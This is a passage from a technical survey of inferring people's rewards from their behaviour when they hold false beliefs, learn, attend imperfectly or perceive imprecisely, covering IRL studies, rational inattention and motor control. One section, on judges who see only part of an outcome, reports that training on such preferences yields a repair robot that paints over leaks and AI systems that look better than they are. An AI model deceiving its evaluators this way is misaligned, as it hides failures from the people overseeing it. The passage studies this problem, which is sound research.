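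This is evidence that people act on a wrong model of the game, but other explanations remain. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably also help a player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues also grant that people may know the true physics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. Since everyone's goal was known, the study measured how well people played, so it doesn't show that the method recovers what a person wants. The evidence for that comes only from simulated users. On average, the unassisted players mildly agreed that they understood the game's physics, which is a reason not to rely on asking people whether their beliefs are right.

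### How much the wrong model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured what an analyst loses by treating a bias as noise. They simulated the demonstrators because they would have had no independent way to know the true reward of real people. Two of their biases are false beliefs about chance. These are optimism or pessimism, which Ghosal and colleagues also simulated, and the illusion of control. A person with the illusion of control replaces each probability $P$ with $P^n$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With a large $n$ she thinks the most likely outcome is certain, and with $n$ near zero she thinks all possible outcomes are equally likely.

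Chan and colleagues used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. They watched a demonstrator for up to 30 steps, updated the probabilities of the candidates by Bayes' rule, and scored the result by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, so lower scores are better. An analyst who ignores the behaviour and keeps a uniform prior over the 64 candidates scores log 64 = 4.16. An analyst who wrongly assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10 could do worse than that. In many cases, an analyst who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

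With the correct model, most biased demonstrators were more informative than perfectly rational ones. With 30 steps, optimists gave the best results, followed by demonstrators under the illusion of control with $n$ = 0.1 and then Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with β = 10. The closed bridge example shows how this can happen. A perfect optimiser who knows the facts takes the bridge every day, so the analyst never learns what she thinks of the other two roads. If she wrongly believes that the bridge is closed, she takes the main road, and he learns that she prefers it to the ring road. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two prizes she values more, while an optimist risks walking past the hole towards the prize she prefers.

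Chan and colleagues prove that, in some decision problems, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while some irrational way of planning reveals it completely. This concerns the best case, though. When they compared biased demonstrators with rational ones, they set each bias to the strength that gave the best inference, and real people's biases need not have that strength. The benefit also requires a precise model of the bias.

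Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data rather than specify it. They trained a neural network to represent the demonstrator's planning method, then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce her behaviour. In their simulated grids, any move could go in an unintended direction. An overconfident demonstrator underestimated this risk and walked close to penalties, while an underconfident one overestimated it and took long detours. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earns when it uses the inferred reward. The first two columns use the same kind of network, trained either on simulated Boltzmann-rational behaviour or on the demonstrator's own. The last column replaces the network with an exact calculation that uses soft values and does not account for the bias.

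| Demonstrator | Network that assumes noise | Network that learns the bias | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 70.7% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Underconfident | 74.7% | 88.5% | 98.9% |
| Overconfident, with noisy choices | 84.1% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
| Underconfident, with noisy choices | 91.3% | 92.4% | 92.1% |

Learning the bias helped in all four cases, but in the first two rows the exact planner did even better, despite being wrong about the demonstrator's beliefs. Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of a learned planner does more harm than the bias, because for a demonstrator with no bias the exact planner scored 98.1% and the networks around 87%. The third row shows the opposite. Over all 12 demonstrators, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, against 86.4% for the network that learns the bias, because it did badly with most of the noisy ones. It is also easy to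 score well on this task, since an analyst can earn nearly all the reward by finding the square with the highest reward, and a person with mistaken ideas about slipping still walks to that square.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Many false beliefs are temporary. A person who has just moved to a city tries several ways home before she settles on one, and her early trips reflect what she hoped to find out as well as what she likes. The exponentiated-return model leaves out her wish to find things out. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows this with a choice among many actions. The first action pays 1. The second pays either +2 or −2 every time, and the learner doesn't know which. All the others pay slightly less than 1. A sensible learner with enough rounds ahead of her tries the second action once. She loses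 at most 3 by doing so, and from then on she knows which action is best.

The exponentiated-return rule uses the average payoff of each action, so if the second action is equally likely to pay +2 or −2, the rule treats it the same as an action that always pays 0. With 100 actions and β = 1, the rule picks the second action 0.4% of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues are concerned with machines that learn too slowly because they follow this rule. An analyst who uses the rule to interpret a person has a related problem, because he gives a reasonable experiment a probability of 0.4% and so takes it as strong evidence that the person expected to enjoy the result.

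The error grows when a learner must take several steps to find out what the reward is. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* describes a row of states with a reward of +1 or −1 at the far end, with equal probability. Each step towards the end carries a tiny penalty, and the learner can leave the row at any point. A learner who plans well walks to the end once to find out which reward is there. Under the exponentiated-return rule, the average reward at the end is zero, so the learner walks on or leaves with equal probability at every step. If there are ten steps, it reaches the end about once in a thousand attempts. An analyst who assumes this rule and watches a person walk straight to the end would have to conclude that she likes the walk.

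Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an analyst can infer in principle from someone who is still learning. One kind they consider is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always choosing the best action, shrinks to zero. The analyst can predict her best action by guessing that it is whatever she did last. Up to a constant, the analyst's total loss from following those guesses is no larger than the learner's. But the analyst can't learn the rest of her reward. If she always takes the same road, she may value that road alone or value all roads equally, and she is a no-regret learner either way.

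The other learner chooses by a softmax over her current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates approach the truth over time. The analyst counts how often she has taken each action and converts the frequencies into rewards, as if her estimates had always been correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method goes to zero. Their bound assumes that β is known and gets worse if she rarely takes some actions.

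Suppose the false sign comes down after the driver has made 20 trips. After 100 trips, the analyst infers that the bridge is better than the main road by 0.39, when the true gap is 1. After 1,000 trips, he infers 0.93. If he knew when she learned the truth, he could get a better estimate by discarding the first 20 trips.

The guarantee doesn't cover a driver who never learns. If the sign stays up, the only way she can find out that the bridge is open is to go there, which she does about once in 3,400 trips. At 250 trips a year, that takes 13 years on average. A false belief that keeps someone away from the evidence against it can therefore persist throughout any data set the analyst is likely to have.

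### Judges who see only part of what happened

People who judge behaviour can also have false beliefs about it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the people who compare results may not see everything that led to them. Suppose a householder compares three repair robots. The first mends a leaking pipe, which is worth +2 to her. The second paints over the damp patch, which is worth −4 because the leak continues. The third leaves the leak visible and reports that it couldn't mend it, which is worth −1. She judges the robots by photographs of the wall, which looks the same whether the pipe was mended or the damp patch was painted over.

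If she believes that 90% of dry walls have been properly repaired, a dry wall is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 to her. At β = 1, she prefers the painted wall to the honest failure 92% of the time. An analyst who assumes that she saw everything infers that painting over a leak is 2.4 better than an honest failure, when it is actually 3 worse. He also infers that painting is as good as mending. If painting is easier, a robot trained on this reward will learn to paint over leaks.

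In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues model the judge as choosing by a softmax over the return she expects, given what she saw. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on her preferences produces systems that look better than they are. They also show that the analyst may be unable to recover her reward even when he knows how she forms her beliefs.

The householder's case shows why. Let $x$ be her reward for a repair and $y$ her reward for a coat of paint. An analyst who knows her beliefs learns from her choices that $0.9x+0.1y=1.4$, which many pairs of numbers satisfy. A neighbour who has the same rewards but thinks that half of all dry walls are painted values a dry wall at −1. This gives a second equation, $0.5x+0.5y=-1$, and the two together yield $x=2$ and $y=-4$. So differences in belief can help the analyst if he knows what each person believes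 and they have the same rewards.

### Can beliefs and rewards be inferred together?

An analyst can't tell from the driver's trips alone whether she dislikes the bridge or thinks it is closed. This is a special case of the ambiguity between planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Reddy and colleagues tested a method that estimates beliefs and rewards from the same demonstrations. It did better than random but much worse than their own method, which learns the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. They add that their method can in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the correct beliefs is then usually too difficult.

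Shah and colleagues' results show that good predictions don't resolve the ambiguity. One version of their method learned the planner and the reward together from scratch, and another did the same but started from a planner trained to be optimal. When the demonstrator was in fact optimal, the version that started from scratch predicted her actions in new grids better than any other method, with 72.4% correct against 63.6% for the other version. But planning with its inferred reward earned only 2.6% of the maximum, against 88.5% for the other version. An analyst who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore pick the one with the far worse inferred reward.

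Watching the driver make more trips across the river, even to different places, doesn't help the analyst either. She would avoid the bridge every time whether she believed it was closed or disliked it. He needs to change her beliefs without changing her tastes, and the simplest way is to give her information. If he tells her that the bridge is open and she starts to use it, her earlier avoidance came from the belief. If she still stays away, she either dislikes the bridge or doesn't trust him.

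Tasks with known rewards are the other main source. To use them, we have to assume that the person has the same beliefs in the experimenter's task as in the task that matters. Shah and colleagues call a similar assumption in their own work strong, because people may have different biases in different tasks. For example, we may be able to predict a good deal about how a pilot will fly from her beliefs about a flight simulator, but little about how she will choose a pension.

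When the analyst has none of this, action noise is arguably the best available default. It gives every action some probability, so no single mistake can rule out the true reward. Assuming a specific bias can do more harm if it is the wrong one, as the student's deleted draft shows. Shah and colleagues' exact planner had no information about its demonstrators' beliefs, yet it did very well with those whose choices weren't noisy. Chan and colleagues found that assuming noise can be worse than relying on the prior, but this may partly reflect the high β they assumed. Guessing a low β, as Ghosal and colleagues advise, would reduce the problem.

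Assuming a low β helps only while the record is short. Suppose the analyst gives even odds to two possible returns for the bridge, −1 and −10. After ten trips on the main road, he favours −10 by 200,000 to 1 if he assumes action noise at β = 1, and by 13 to 1 if he assumes a more cautious β of 0.1. But after 100 such trips, even β = 0.1 leads him to favour −10 by 100 billion to 1, because he counts every trip as separate evidence when one false sign explains them all.

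The default becomes much safer if he allows a small probability, say 5%, that she wrongly believes the bridge is closed. The odds in favour of −10 then never exceed 20 to 1, however long the record is. If he tells her the bridge is open, and she believes him and takes it the next day, that one trip shifts the odds to about 120 to 1 in favour of −1. Without the 5%, ten earlier trips on the main road would outweigh that bridge trip.

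## Can noise in beliefs look the same as noise in actions?

The driver who trusted the out-of-date sign was wrong in the same way every day, but a driver's errors in belief can also vary from day to day. Suppose she doesn't know how heavy the traffic is, and looking it up properly takes time. She glances at a map, forms a rough impression and leaves. Her choices then scatter around the best route, much as they would if she knew the traffic exactly and sometimes took a wrong turn by accident. Economists call it rational inattention when a person who doesn't know what her options are worth gathers only as much information as justifies the effort, then takes the option that looks best.

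### How costly information produces a softmax

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what such a person chooses. Let $v$ be the list of today's payoffs, with $v_i$ for option $i$. She starts with a prior belief about how likely each list is and may ask any questions she likes. Information costs her λ per unit, measured as the expected fall in the entropy of her beliefs. If each yes-or-no question has a fixed price, this cost is proportional to the number of questions she expects to need.

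She never pays to distinguish two pieces of news that would lead to the same choice. We can therefore leave the news out and describe her strategy by $P_i(v)$, the probability that she ends up with option $i$ when the payoffs are $v$. Let $P_i^0$ be the average of $P_i(v)$ over her prior, which is how often she chooses option $i$ overall. She maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i v_iP_i(v)\Big]-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i P_i(v)\log P_i(v)\Big]-\sum_i P_i^0\log P_i^0\Big).$$

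The large bracket is the information that her choice carries about the payoffs. It is zero if she chooses in the same way whatever the payoffs are. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P_i(v)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\mu(v)$ to make the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$v_i-\lambda\log P_i(v)+\lambda\log P_i^0=\mu(v)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_i(v)=\frac{P_i^0\exp(v_i/\lambda)}{\sum_jP_j^0\exp(v_j/\lambda)}.$$

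This is a softmax with λ as the temperature, so β is 1/λ. Unlike the ordinary softmax, it has a factor $P_i^0$ that favours the options she usually picks. That factor depends on her prior and on λ, but not on today's payoffs. If her prior treats the options alike, the factors are equal and cancel. Her choices then follow exactly the exponentiated-return model of a single decision, even though she always takes the option that looks best to her.

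### Nine to one between equal routes

The factor $P_i^0$ is a problem when the options differ in advance. Suppose the bridge and the main road are equally good on 50% of days, the bridge is better by 1.95 on 40%, and the main road is better by 1.95 on 10%. The driver knows these frequencies but not which kind of day it is, and λ is 1. Solving for $P^0$ gives 90% for the bridge and 10% for the main road.

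| Kind of day | Share of days | True advantage of the bridge | Trips by the bridge | Advantage inferred by a plain softmax, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge better | 40% | +1.95 | 98% | +4.15 |
| Equally good | 50% | 0 | 90% | +2.20 |
| Main road better | 10% | −1.95 | 56% | +0.25 |

On days when the routes are equally good, she takes the bridge nine times out of ten, because it is usually at least as good and she seldom checks. An analyst who knows what kind of day it is and assumes that she does too will infer a gap of log 9 = 2.20 between the routes when there is none. The inferred gap is the same in every row, so on days when the main road is better, the analyst will wrongly rank the bridge above it.

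She isn't careless by her own standards. If she never checked, she would always take the bridge, which is better than always taking the main road by 0.585 on average. Checking raises this advantage by 0.073, at an information cost of 0.062. If the information cost were above 1.41 per unit, she would stop checking and take the bridge every day, and the inferred gap would have no finite value.

### What the temperature measures

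Under this account, the temperature reflects how hard information is to get in the setting where the analyst observed her. Suppose the city puts a live traffic display at the junction, which lowers λ from 1 to 0.5. Her tastes and her care in acting on her beliefs stay the same. Her share of bridge trips falls from 56% to 8% on days when the main road is better, and from 90% to 81% on days when the routes are equally good. An analyst who had attributed her earlier choices to taste and errors in acting would expect the display to have no effect.

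Raising the stakes has the same effect as making information easier to get. Matějka and McKay point out that multiplying every payoff by a constant $c$ is equivalent to dividing λ by $c$, since she attends more closely when more depends on her choice. So if the difference between the routes doubles from 1.95 to 3.9, she behaves as she does with the display. If the analyst who believed in the 2.20 doubles all his inferred rewards, he expects her to take the bridge on 99% of the days when the routes are equal and on 62% of the days when the main road is better, but the true figures are 81% and 8%.

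Even this scaling rule depends on whether people can process more information when the stakes rise. In Christopher Sims's earlier version of the theory, a person's capacity for processing information is fixed. Doubling the stakes would then leave her choices unchanged, so the temperature, measured in units of payoff, would double. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (2020) reports that in decisions about rewards at different delays, the fitted β rose significantly with the size of the rewards. A temperature estimated from small rewards would therefore overstate the noise in choices about large ones. As the paper acknowledges, its theory assumes this effect, so the finding doesn't test rational inattention against competing theories.

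Information can also have more than one price. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, distinguishes the cost of learning what the options are from the cost of learning which one suits one's circumstances. Someone choosing health insurance may be unsure what each plan covers and also which illnesses she will get, and clearer brochures help only with the former. In his model the weight of a plan $x$ is

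$$\phi(x)^{\eta}\,p(x)^{1-\eta}\exp\big(u(x,\theta)/\lambda\big),$$

where $u(x,\theta)$ is its value in circumstances θ, $p(x)$ is how often she chooses it overall, and $\phi(x)$ is how often she comes across it. The number η, between 0 and 1, is the relative cost of finding out what the options are. At η = 0.5, showing a plan twice as often multiplies its odds by 1.41, if $p(x)$ stays the same. An analyst who uses a plain softmax with β = 1 will report that she likes the plan better by 0.35, although the only change was in how a website arranged its list.

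### The general equivalence

In the economists' model described earlier, a fully informed person adds a hidden term $\varepsilon_i$ to each reward, and her choices can also follow a softmax. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) proves that her resemblance to the inattentive person extends well beyond the softmax.

Their construction starts from the average value of the best option, $W(v)=\mathbb{E}[\max_i(v_i+\varepsilon_i)]$. From $W$ they derive a function of the choice probabilities,

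$$W^{*}(q)=\max_v\Big\{\sum_iq_iv_i-W(v)\Big\},$$

and they call $-W^{*}$ a generalised entropy. If the hidden terms have the Gumbel distribution that yields a softmax, $-W^{*}$ is ordinary entropy. Other distributions give other entropies, and from each one they build a price for information. The price is the generalised entropy of a person's overall choice frequencies, minus the average generalised entropy of her choices given the payoffs.

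For every model with hidden terms, there is an inattentive person with such a cost who makes the same choices with the same probabilities, and vice versa. This equivalence requires a finite set of possible payoffs. The hidden terms must also have finite averages, be independent of the known rewards, and have a continuous joint distribution that covers every combination of values. An option that the inattentive person never picks gets a reward of minus infinity in the model with hidden terms. The theorem does not cover costs outside this family, such as one based on $-\sum_i\log p_i$.

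The two people's payoffs differ only by a constant for each option, which is $\lambda\log P_i^0$ for ordinary entropy. In the driver's case these constants differ by 2.20. So the inattentive driver makes the same choices as a fully informed one who gets an extra 2.20 from the bridge every day, perhaps because she likes the view. While the traffic keeps its usual pattern, the analyst can't tell the two drivers apart, however long he watches.

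Other information costs can create apparent preferences even among options that look identical in advance. Fosgerau and colleagues give an example with five options whose payoffs come from the same distribution. The options form a group of three and a group of two, and learning about one option also helps with the rest of its group. The simulated person picks each option in the larger group 22.1% of the time and each option in the smaller group 16.9% of the time, whereas under ordinary entropy she would pick each option 20% of the time. She also finds the best option 35.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% under ordinary entropy. An analyst who treats her as fully informed will conclude that she prefers the larger group, when its options are only easier for her to learn about.

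### Changing what the person expects

The published version of the paper (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) states the equivalence for one given prior, so an analyst can look for a difference when the prior changes. If roadworks elsewhere make the main road the better route as often as the bridge, the inattentive driver will come to split her trips evenly on days when the two are equal, while the driver who likes the view will still take the bridge nine times out of ten. The analyst has to wait until the inattentive driver has noticed the new pattern, and has to be sure that the roadworks haven't changed the view.

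Adding an option can also distinguish noise in beliefs from noise in actions. Suppose a back street is worth 0 on 70% of days and 1 on the rest, the main road is always worth 0.5, and λ is 1. It isn't worthwhile to check which kind of day it is, so she always takes the main road. Now a tunnel opens that is worth 10 on the days when the back street is worth 0, and −10 on the others, which makes checking worthwhile. She takes the tunnel on nearly every day that it is worth 10, and on the other days she knows enough to take the back street, which she had never used before. In a model with hidden terms that don't change, a new option can never make an old one more likely to be chosen. The example is adapted from Matějka and McKay.

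Their model also treats duplicates differently from a plain softmax. Adding a service lane that the driver knows is exactly as good as the main road doesn't change the bridge's share of trips, because she has nothing to learn by comparing the lane with the road. In the exponentiated-return model, listing the lane separately on the map reduced the bridge's share.

Experimenters can control all this in a laboratory, where they know the payoffs and what participants expect. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) summarises several such studies. Caplin and Dean (2015) found the exact conditions under which choices are consistent with optimal learning at some cost. In experiments by Dean and Neligh (2023), participants' choices were broadly consistent with optimal learning when the form of the cost was left open. This supports the idea that people direct their attention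 sensibly, but doesn't show that the cost is the entropy cost that leads to a softmax.

### Response times and runs of errors

An analyst who can time the choices has another source of evidence. Psychologists often model quick decisions as the accumulation of evidence. A running total drifts towards the better option, with random fluctuations, and the person chooses when it reaches one of two thresholds. If the total starts halfway between thresholds at $+a$ and $-a$, has drift $d$ and fluctuates with variance 1 per unit of time, then

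$$P(\text{better option})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-2ad)},\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{a}{d}\tanh(ad).$$

The choice probability is again a softmax, but the decision time depends on $a$ and $d$ separately. Someone with $a=1$ and $d=1$ picks the better option 88% of the time. Someone with $a=2$ and $d=0.5$ does too, but takes four times as long because they demand more evidence and gather it more slowly. If errors occurred only in carrying out a choice after an exact evaluation, close decisions would have no reason to take longer than easy ones.

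Decision times can also help explain the nine-to-one split. If the driver really prefers the bridge and starts from the halfway point, her rare main-road choices take as long on average as her bridge choices. If the routes are equally good but her expectations start the total close enough to the bridge threshold to produce the same split, her main-road choices take about five times as long on average. This comparison assumes that expectations move the starting point and tastes move the drift, but a person's tastes might well move both. Without the times, the analyst can't tell the two cases apart. Fosgerau and colleagues cite 2016 work by Ryan Webb showing an equivalence between models of this kind and models with hidden terms.

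If a person looks afresh each time, runs of errors don't distinguish inattention from action noise, because the errors are independent in both accounts. Suppose the main road is the better route for ten days in a row while the driver still expects the usual pattern. The chance that she takes the bridge on all ten days is 0.3% if she checks every morning, but 56% if she checks only on the first morning and relies on that answer for the rest. A run of identical mistakes is therefore evidence of a lasting belief, such as her belief in the sign.

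### What it takes to identify the inattentive person

Two papers from 2026 ask what an analyst can recover from ordinary choice data, without a laboratory. Wang studies workers who decide whether to take a posted job. The payoff from refusing is 0 and the payoff from accepting is

$$U=\alpha+\delta Z+\Omega,$$

where $Z$ is the wage and Ω is how well the job suits this particular worker. She knows how Ω varies in general but has to pay for information about her own. The cost of information λ depends on an observed characteristic $X$, such as the clarity of the description.

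Wang proves that choices can be used to recover the payoff coefficients, the cost of information at each value of $X$ and the whole distribution of Ω, without assuming a formula for the last two. The proof requires that the wage shifts the payoff, that $X$ shifts the cost of information without affecting the known part of the payoff, and that Ω is independent of both. The share of workers who accept goes from 0 to 1 as the wage rises, so we can treat it as the distribution of a reservation wage. If the cost of information is zero, reservation wages vary as much as Ω does. If the cost is high, workers judge the job by its average payoff, and their reservation wages bunch together. Wang uses the average and spread of this distribution to recover the unknowns, but only up to a choice of unit, as with β and the reward.

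He applies the method to data that Dube and colleagues collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Estimated information costs were close to zero when the description specified both the task and the amount of work. The fitted model gives the following predictions.

| Cost of information | Average chance of taking a task | Wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.62% | 0.287 |
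| Halved | 8.90% | 0.068 |
| Zero | 12.87% | 0.037 |

An analyst who assumed workers were fully informed would conclude from the low uptake that they disliked the work, and from their response to wages that they cared strongly about money. According to the model, both come largely from the effort of finding out what the task involves. The last two rows are calculations, not observations, and they depend on Ω and $X$ being independent. That assumption fails if employers who write clear descriptions also offer more pleasant tasks.

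Wang assumes that the workers' general expectations are correct. The analyst is best placed when he knows that the prior is correct, but Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, also consider an analyst who doesn't know the person's prior, which may be wrong. They split the payoffs, the prior and the cost of information each into a part that depends on observed characteristics and a part that may vary between people in ways the analyst can't see. With enough observed variation, he can identify the parts that depend on observed characteristics, whatever the prior is. He can also identify the prior if there are no hidden differences between people. If there are, he can identify it only by assuming that people's expectations are close to the truth.

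These results require characteristics that shift one component without affecting the others. Kristensen and Zhu show that without them, and with little known about the model's structure, the analyst learns very little. The analyst also learns little from people who never choose some of the options, like the driver who has stopped checking and always takes the bridge. Kristensen and Zhu contrast their approach with Wang's, which relies on observing cases where information costs approach zero. Theirs doesn't, so it is more useful where nobody is close to fully informed. Neither paper covers long sequences of decisions, which most IRL involves.

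An analyst can instead make no assumptions about what people know. Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, look for every set of preferences that could explain the choices under some pattern of information, which gives a range of values rather than a single one. In their simulations, wrong assumptions about information could lead to estimates far from the truth. When they studied the 2017 British general election, assuming that voters were fully informed, or that they were completely uninformed, led to several conclusions about voters' preferences that their method did not clearly support.

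### Small bets and imprecise numbers

People can misjudge payoffs even when the numbers are in front of them. Many turn down small bets at better than fair odds. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if they did this because each additional euro is worth less to them, they would also have to turn down enormously favourable bets with moderate losses, which they don't seem to do. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) suggests that people want as much money as possible but perceive the amounts imprecisely.

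In their model, a sum of money $X$ produces an impression $r_x$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\log X$ and variance $\nu^2$. The logarithm comes from experiments in which people judge which of two clouds of dots is larger. Their accuracy depends on the ratio of the two numbers and not on the difference. The person also knows from experience which sums are usual. The logarithms of the sums on offer are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. Her best estimate of $X$ is then proportional to $\exp(b\,r_x)$, where

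$$b=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}.$$

The estimate leans towards the usual sums, and more so the blurrier the impression. Offered a probability $p$ of winning $X$ or a certain payment $C$, she takes the bet if $p$ times her estimate of $X$ exceeds her estimate of $C$. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, this happens with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\log(X/C)-\tfrac1b\log(1/p)}{\sqrt2\,\nu}\right).$$

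She is indifferent when $X/C=(1/p)^{1/b}$, whereas a person who judged by the true average would be indifferent at $1/p$.

| Blur ν compared with σ | b | Prize that makes a 50% chance as attractive as a sure €10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | €20 |
| half as large | 0.8 | €23.80 |
| equal | 0.5 | €40 |

The premium is the same percentage for a one-euro bet as for a hundred-euro bet. An analyst who models her with utility $x^b$ and puts normal noise on the logarithm of each option's value gets exactly the same choice probabilities. He will report that she dislikes risk, and an assistant acting on his report would steer her away from good bets that she would take if someone did the arithmetic for her.

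The two accounts differ in what happens when people's perception of the amounts becomes more or less precise. Khaw and colleagues found that participants whose choices were more random also tended to be more averse to small risks, and Garcia and colleagues replicated the result. The replication also linked both tendencies to a separate measure of how imprecisely a person represents numbers. Gerhardt and colleagues made participants look more risk-averse by giving them more to keep in mind, which is hard to explain if risk aversion is a stable taste. Khaw and colleagues don't claim that all decisions about money work this way, and people can easily tell a sure $20 from a sure $22. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) uses cognitive noise to explain why risk attitudes change with the stakes, and why they change more when people put a price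 on a gamble than when they choose between two options. The risk attitude an analyst infers therefore depends on how participants are asked.

### Blurred vision or reluctance to move

The same ambiguity arises in movement. Suppose a person reaches for targets whose distance from the centre varies with standard deviation σ, and on average she covers only 80% of the distance. Either blurred vision or a dislike of effort would explain this. If her visual error has standard deviation σ/2, her best estimate of each position is on average 80% of the way out, by the same formula as for $b$. If she instead sees perfectly but minimises the squared error plus 0.25 times the square of the distance moved, she also stops at 80%. An analyst who assumes perfect vision will conclude that she dislikes effort, even if blurred vision is the only cause.

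The scatter of her reaches can help distinguish blurred vision from reluctance. Blurred vision makes her land in different places on repeated attempts at the same target, while reluctance alone makes her stop at the same place each time. Unsteady muscles also cause scatter, so the analyst has to model vision, muscles and costs together. Straub and Koeppl (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, do this for tasks in which the person sees only part of the situation and may move to see more. Their method models the noise in the person's senses and movements explicitly and approximates the system by a linear one around each point of the observed path, which gives an approximate likelihood for the noise and the costs together. They report that it separates the noise from the costs in versions of two standard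 control problems and in two tasks with human participants.

The best check compares the inferred visual uncertainty with a separate measurement of it. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, used data from people who followed a moving target with a computer mouse, and from a standard test in which people chose between two stimuli of the same kind. A model with behavioural costs gave estimates of visual uncertainty that agreed better with the standard test than those from a model that only tracks the target's position. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, later reported that their program had multiplied the standard test's estimates by √2 instead of dividing by it, which made them twice as large as they should have been. The conclusions stayed qualitatively the same.

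At the lowest contrast, when the target was hardest to see, every model's estimate was far from the standard test's. This discrepancy did not appear when the same models were used on simulated data, so Straub and Rothkopf suspect that the models leave out something in people's behaviour. One possibility is that the costs change when the target is barely visible. The method can't separate cost from perception if it assumes constant costs while both are changing.
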